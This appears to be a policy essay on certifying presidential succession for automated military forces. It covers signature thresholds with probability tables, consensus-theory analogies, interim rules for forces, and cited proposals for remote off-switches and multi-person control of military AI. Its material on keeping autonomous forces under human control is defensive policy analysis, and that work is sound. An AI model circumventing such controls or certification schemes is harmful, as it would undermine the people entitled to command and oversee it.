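Courts can rule quickly. Venezuela's supreme court ruled within a day of Nicolás Maduro's capture, whereas South Korea's Constitutional Court took 87 days to rule in Han Duck-soo's case. But the faster ruling also suited the governing party, so a ruling's speed is a poor guide to its quality. American judges would probably be more willing to confirm that someone had sent a document than to decide whether a president was fit.

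Representative Jamie Raskin's draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026), reserves eight of the commission's 17 seats for physicians, four of them psychiatrists. Another eight go to former officials, who must have been president, vice president, surgeon general or the head of one of four senior departments. A president could not block a finding by refusing an examination, because the commission would take the refusal into account. The draft also makes the commission the body that carries out Section 4, which partly addresses Senator Gore's old worry about two rival bodies. But both houses must first vote to order an examination, and the timetable after that is as slow as in Raskin's 2017 bill.

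The draft sensibly bars serving members of the armed forces, including reservists, from certifying the successor, because officers should not choose their own commander. But after an attack they may be the only people with working radios, and they could safely attest to lesser facts, such as that a command post has stopped answering.

A mixed body looks best for most purposes. It might consist of a judge, a physician, an officer of Congress and a former official from each party, each living in a different city. People with little in common would then have to conspire to certify a false successor.

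### How many signatures to require

Suppose that such a body has five members. In a crisis, each is reachable with probability 0.6, and each is corrupt with probability 0.1, whether through bribery, threats or a stolen key. Suppose also that all these chances are independent. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. The chance that exactly *k* of the five are reachable, or corrupt, is then:

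```
P(exactly k of 5) = C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k)
```

C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of five, and *p* is the chance that a given member is reachable (0.6) or corrupt (0.1). A body that needs three signatures fails if fewer than three members are reachable. The chances that zero, one or two are reachable are 0.0102, 0.0768 and 0.2304, which add up to 31.7 per cent. Plotters capture the body if three or more members are corrupt, which has a 0.9 per cent chance.

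| Signatures needed | Too few members reachable | Enough corrupt members to certify a false successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 66.3% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 0.001% |

(The last column assumes that corrupt members can always be reached, which is pessimistic.)

The choice between requiring two signatures and three depends on what the force does without a certificate. If it collapses, the three-signature rule's failure rate of nearly a third is intolerable, and requiring only two may be worth the risk of capture. If it can defend itself and wait for some hours, three is clearly better, because handing the whole force to a usurper is much harder to undo than a delay.

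A larger body could improve both figures. With nine members and four signatures, the same assumptions give a failure rate of 9.9 per cent and a capture rate of 0.8 per cent. But two separate groups of four could each certify a different successor.

The arithmetic also makes every version look better than it is, because it treats each member's risk as independent, and real attacks and conspiracies can affect several members at once. Suppose the five work in one building, and only a strike on that building could silence them. Each is still reachable 60 per cent of the time, but they are all reachable or all unreachable together, so the body fails 40 per cent of the time whether it needs one signature or five. Likewise, if a single conspiracy would corrupt all five or none, the chance of capture is 10 per cent at every threshold. Even if only half of each member's 10 per cent risk comes from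 one plot that would corrupt everybody, the chance of capturing three rises from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent.

One military campaign can threaten many certifiers at once, as happened recently in Iran. After a strike killed Ali Khamenei, the Middle East Institute's *After Khamenei, Iran Enters Its Most Uncertain Transition Since 1979* asked whether the elderly clerics who had to elect his successor could physically meet, with travel routes obstructed and secure communications uncertain. They named a leader about a week after the strike, but a force could not have waited a week for every decision. Retired officials would not necessarily be safe as certifiers either. Israeli officials said they were targeting the "entire Iranian leadership", including former officials, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026).

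The certifying body is harder to bomb if its members live apart and harder to hack if their signing devices come from different makers. It should also count signatures against its full membership, including members who are dead or missing. Otherwise an attacker could kill the honest majority and leave the rest to certify whomever they liked. Raskin's draft has a similar weakness in peacetime. If one party's leaders refused to appoint anyone, the other party's appointees would make up the whole commission, though the Office of Rep. Greg Stanton's *Stanton, Colleagues Introduce Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity* (2026) calls it nonpartisan.

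### Units that cannot hear each other

Suppose an attack cuts the links between the Atlantic and Pacific fleets. Two certifiers can reach the Atlantic fleet. They believe the Speaker is dead, so they name the president pro tempore. Two others can reach the Pacific fleet, and they name the Speaker, who has just landed in Hawaii. If two signatures are enough, each fleet has a valid certificate, but the certificates name different commanders.

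Requiring three of the five people to sign prevents this, because any two groups of three share a member, and an honest member won't sign for two successors. In this case, though, neither fleet can get three signatures, so neither has a successor.

When two fleets lose contact, no procedure can guarantee that each will always name a commander and that both will name the same one. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that if a computer network splits into parts that cannot communicate, it cannot both answer every request and keep all its answers consistent. Similarly, neither fleet knows what news the other has received. If one must name a commander anyway, it may contradict the other, so a rule that guarantees agreement must sometimes leave a fleet without a named commander.

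Slow links cause trouble even without a complete break. In 1985 Lynch, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson proved that no procedure without an element of chance can guarantee agreement in a group where messages can take any length of time and one member may fail. The other members can't tell a dead member from a slow one, just as they couldn't tell a dead Speaker from a missing one. Engineers usually deal with this by setting a time limit and accepting that the system will occasionally stall.

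A corrupt certifier makes things worse by signing for both sides. Leslie Lamport and two colleagues described this problem in 1982 with a story about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors and send conflicting messages to the others. If a certificate needs three signatures out of five, two rival groups of signers might share only one member, who could be a traitor. If it needs four, any two groups share at least three members, so two traitors could not produce rival certificates. But on the illustrative figures, a body that needs four signatures fails two-thirds of the time.

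Having certificates expire after, say, 12 hours unless the certifiers renewed them would limit the harm from a fleet following the wrong claimant. But a fleet cut off from a healthy, lawful successor would also stop obeying her.

### What a force may do in the meantime

The table compares five possible rules for what a force may do until it receives a certificate, using three cases. In the decapitation strike, an attack kills the president and several successors. In the contested declaration, the president disputes the vice president and Cabinet's declaration under Section 4 that he is unable to serve. In the third case, a usurper falsely claims that a healthy president is unable to serve and that he himself is now in charge.

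| Interim rule | Decapitation strike | Contested Section 4 declaration | Usurper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the last undisputed holder | Fails, because the holder is dead | Depends on how quickly the president objected | Works |
| Obey the next in line | Works if someone can confirm who is alive | Vice president commands, as on the dominant reading | Fails, because a false claim displaces the president |
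| Continue only orders already given | Defence continues, and so do any mistakes | Works, unless the president has just ordered something reckless | Works, unless the usurper got an order in first |
| Self-defence only | The force survives but cannot strike back | Works at little cost for some days | Usurper cannot use the force, but neither can the president |
| Hand control to named human commanders | Works if they survive and can reach the units | Commanders must choose a claimant or hold still | Works, unless they are in the plot |

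If a force obeys the last undisputed holder of the president's powers, control can depend on how quickly the president objects. If the vice president takes over at noon and the president first protests at two, the vice president was the undisputed holder for two hours and keeps command of the force. If the president protests at 12:01, a programmer could reasonably decide that the vice president never held the powers undisputed. The force would then keep obeying the president, who could defeat Section 4 by protesting immediately.

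The rule of obeying the next in line has a different weakness, because officials may have the wrong line in mind. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes notes from a meeting between Lyndon Johnson and the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964. According to the notes, if commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands", meaning the defense secretary's. There was no vice president at the time, so the Speaker was next in the line of succession, but the notes don't mention him. Johnson's advisers seem to have been thinking of the chain of command instead.

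Orders given in advance depend on what their writers assumed at the time. Eisenhower, for example, issued advance instructions on nuclear weapons, which Johnson kept in updated form under the code name "Furtherance". Burr reports that until October 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared in an attack, no matter which country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that this was "dangerous". Johnson approved new instructions that allowed a limited response and required a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

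Iran's isolated units ran into a milder form of the same difficulty in March 2026. When Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi disowned the strike on Oman, he said the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, according to Arab Times. If so, some units either had not received the warning or interpreted it differently.

Self-defence is the easiest rule to justify but one of the hardest to define. It clearly lets a drone shoot down a missile heading for the ship it guards. It is less clear whether the drone may destroy the launcher before it fires again, or protect an allied tanker a few miles away. Designers would have to settle such cases beforehand, and a broad definition of self-defence could end up allowing drones to fight the whole war.

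Naming commanders in advance puts people back in charge, but it doesn't guarantee that forces will receive their orders. The Institute for the Study of War cites a New York Times report that Khamenei had chosen the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, as a "de facto deputy" to command the armed forces if the United States attacked. The day after the first strikes, Iran's missile waves were small and seemed poorly coordinated. Unnamed sources told opposition media that some commanders had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of being hit. Those sources may be unreliable, and the bombing of launchers could also explain the small waves.

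None of the five rules works in all three cases, so a combination seems better. The force would defend itself and whatever it was already protecting, under orders that expire. Any other action would need the agreement of at least two named commanders in different places, and no new claimant could take control without a certificate. Forethought suggests a similar rule for ordinary times, in which larger changes to a force's objectives need approval from more people. It also recommends a hard-coded off-switch that humans can operate remotely and that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. Whoever held that switch would share in command, so using it should also require more than one person.

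### Whether restraint invites attack

The main objection to such caution is that an enemy could exploit it by starting a succession dispute, through a killing, a forged declaration or a convincing rumour. A force that cannot retaliate also deters less. The risk is greatest in a decapitation strike, when the lawful successor may need the force most.

A good solution is to give automated forces different rules for defence against foreign attack and for use at home. Rival claimants to the presidency will usually both want to stop a missile heading for Norfolk, so broad standing orders to intercept it favour neither. At home, they may be fighting over the automated force itself, and almost any order to use it helps one side against the other.

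Cold War presidents made a comparable distinction for nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, they would allow almost automatic use for defence, for example against incoming bombers, but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an insurrection. The ban would also partly address the worry that a plotter could win with a tenth of the force while the rest stood idle, because the plotter's machines would not fire on citizens either unless someone had tampered with them.

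The reply is weaker when claimants disagree about the war itself. In the earlier example of a night attack, the president pro tempore ordered retaliation and the secretary of state ordered the forces to hold their fire. Standing orders could cover interception but not retaliation, which can usually wait until someone has a certificate. The delay might give an enemy an extra day, but it would not rule out retaliation.

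It is also sometimes hard to classify a use of force as domestic or foreign. On 11 September 2001, the aircraft that Dick Cheney wanted to shoot down was over American soil with American passengers on board. A strict ban would have barred an autonomous interceptor from acting and left the decision to a pilot and the people giving him orders. That seems right, even though they handled the decision badly that day.

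### Who writes the rule, and who may change it

Executive branch officials drafted the Furtherance instructions in secret. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended the 1968 changes in a memorandum of 25 September. According to notes of the October meeting, published by the National Security Archive, all the Joint Chiefs and commanders had been consulted and those present agreed. Johnson approved the changes the next day, and nothing in the public record suggests that Congress was involved. Burr wonders why nobody fixed the instructions sooner, especially under McNamara, who wanted more flexibility in nuclear planning. Perhaps too few people were allowed to read them.

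The Pentagon briefed all the senior commanders on the change before the Joint Chiefs set a date and time for the new instructions to take effect. An automated force would need a similar procedure, because a half-finished update could leave two squadrons obeying different people. A unit that was out of contact would still miss the change, so each certificate should identify the version of the rule under which the certifiers signed it.

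A president who could amend the rule alone could do so the day before his Cabinet declared him unable to serve. The secretary of defense has a similar conflict of interest, since he can sign a declaration and is himself in the line of succession. Forethought observes that laws are hard to establish and remove, while company policies are easy to adopt and drop. The difficulty of removing a law is an advantage for this rule.

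Congress could set the main points by statute and let the Pentagon handle the engineering. Changing the list of certifiers or the number of signatures might require approval from both branches and a 60-day delay. Engineers would still need to repair faults quickly, so they could be allowed to switch off a broken function at once, but not to change whom the force obeys.

The certifiers also need limits, or they could put the whole force behind a coup. They could seize less power if they could attest only to listed facts, in certificates that soon expire.

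Much of the rule should be public, including which offices certify, how many of them must sign, and the limits on using the forces at home. Officers could then recognise a false certificate, and citizens could object to a bad rule before anyone relied on it. As with the continuity plans, secrecy makes most sense for people's movements and keys, but here it also makes sense for the exact limits of defence against foreign attack. Ronald Reagan's planners included the option of launching missiles on warning of an attack partly to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive (2019). Such uncertainty may deter an enemy, but making American officers uncertain about who can command them would bring little benefit. For military AI in general, Forethought proposes publishing a redacted version of the rules and giving the full text to several trusted groups, including legislators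 from all the major parties.

Besides naming the certifiers, Congress should give the certificate legal effect, so that an officer who relied on it in good faith would not face punishment if a court later found that someone else had been president. The statute should also set out the interim rule. Congress's constitutional power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces" seems a sound basis for it. A president might still object that Congress was interfering with his command, but that objection would be weaker against a law on how forces establish who the commander is than against one that forbade an undisputed commander to give certain orders.

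A statute could not make a Section 4 transfer wait for a certificate, because the amendment says the vice president takes over "immediately". The certificate could only be evidence that the transfer had happened, so an automated force might still be following the wrong person for a few minutes. Neale says a president in good health might be reluctant to sign a law giving the Cabinet's role to another body. Neale also says Congress could make such a body's mandate expire with each administration. Each new president would then have a chance to end it by refusing to sign the renewal, so a permanent body seems safer.

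Congress should also pay for regular drills. Jimmy Carter's 1980 directive on dispersed successors ordered a series of tests and exercises, according to the Office of the Historian. In a modern drill, organizers could ask the certifiers, without warning, to sign for a fictional successor, then check an hour later which name each unit had accepted. After a few years, Congress would have a measured figure to replace the assumed 0.6, at least for peacetime.
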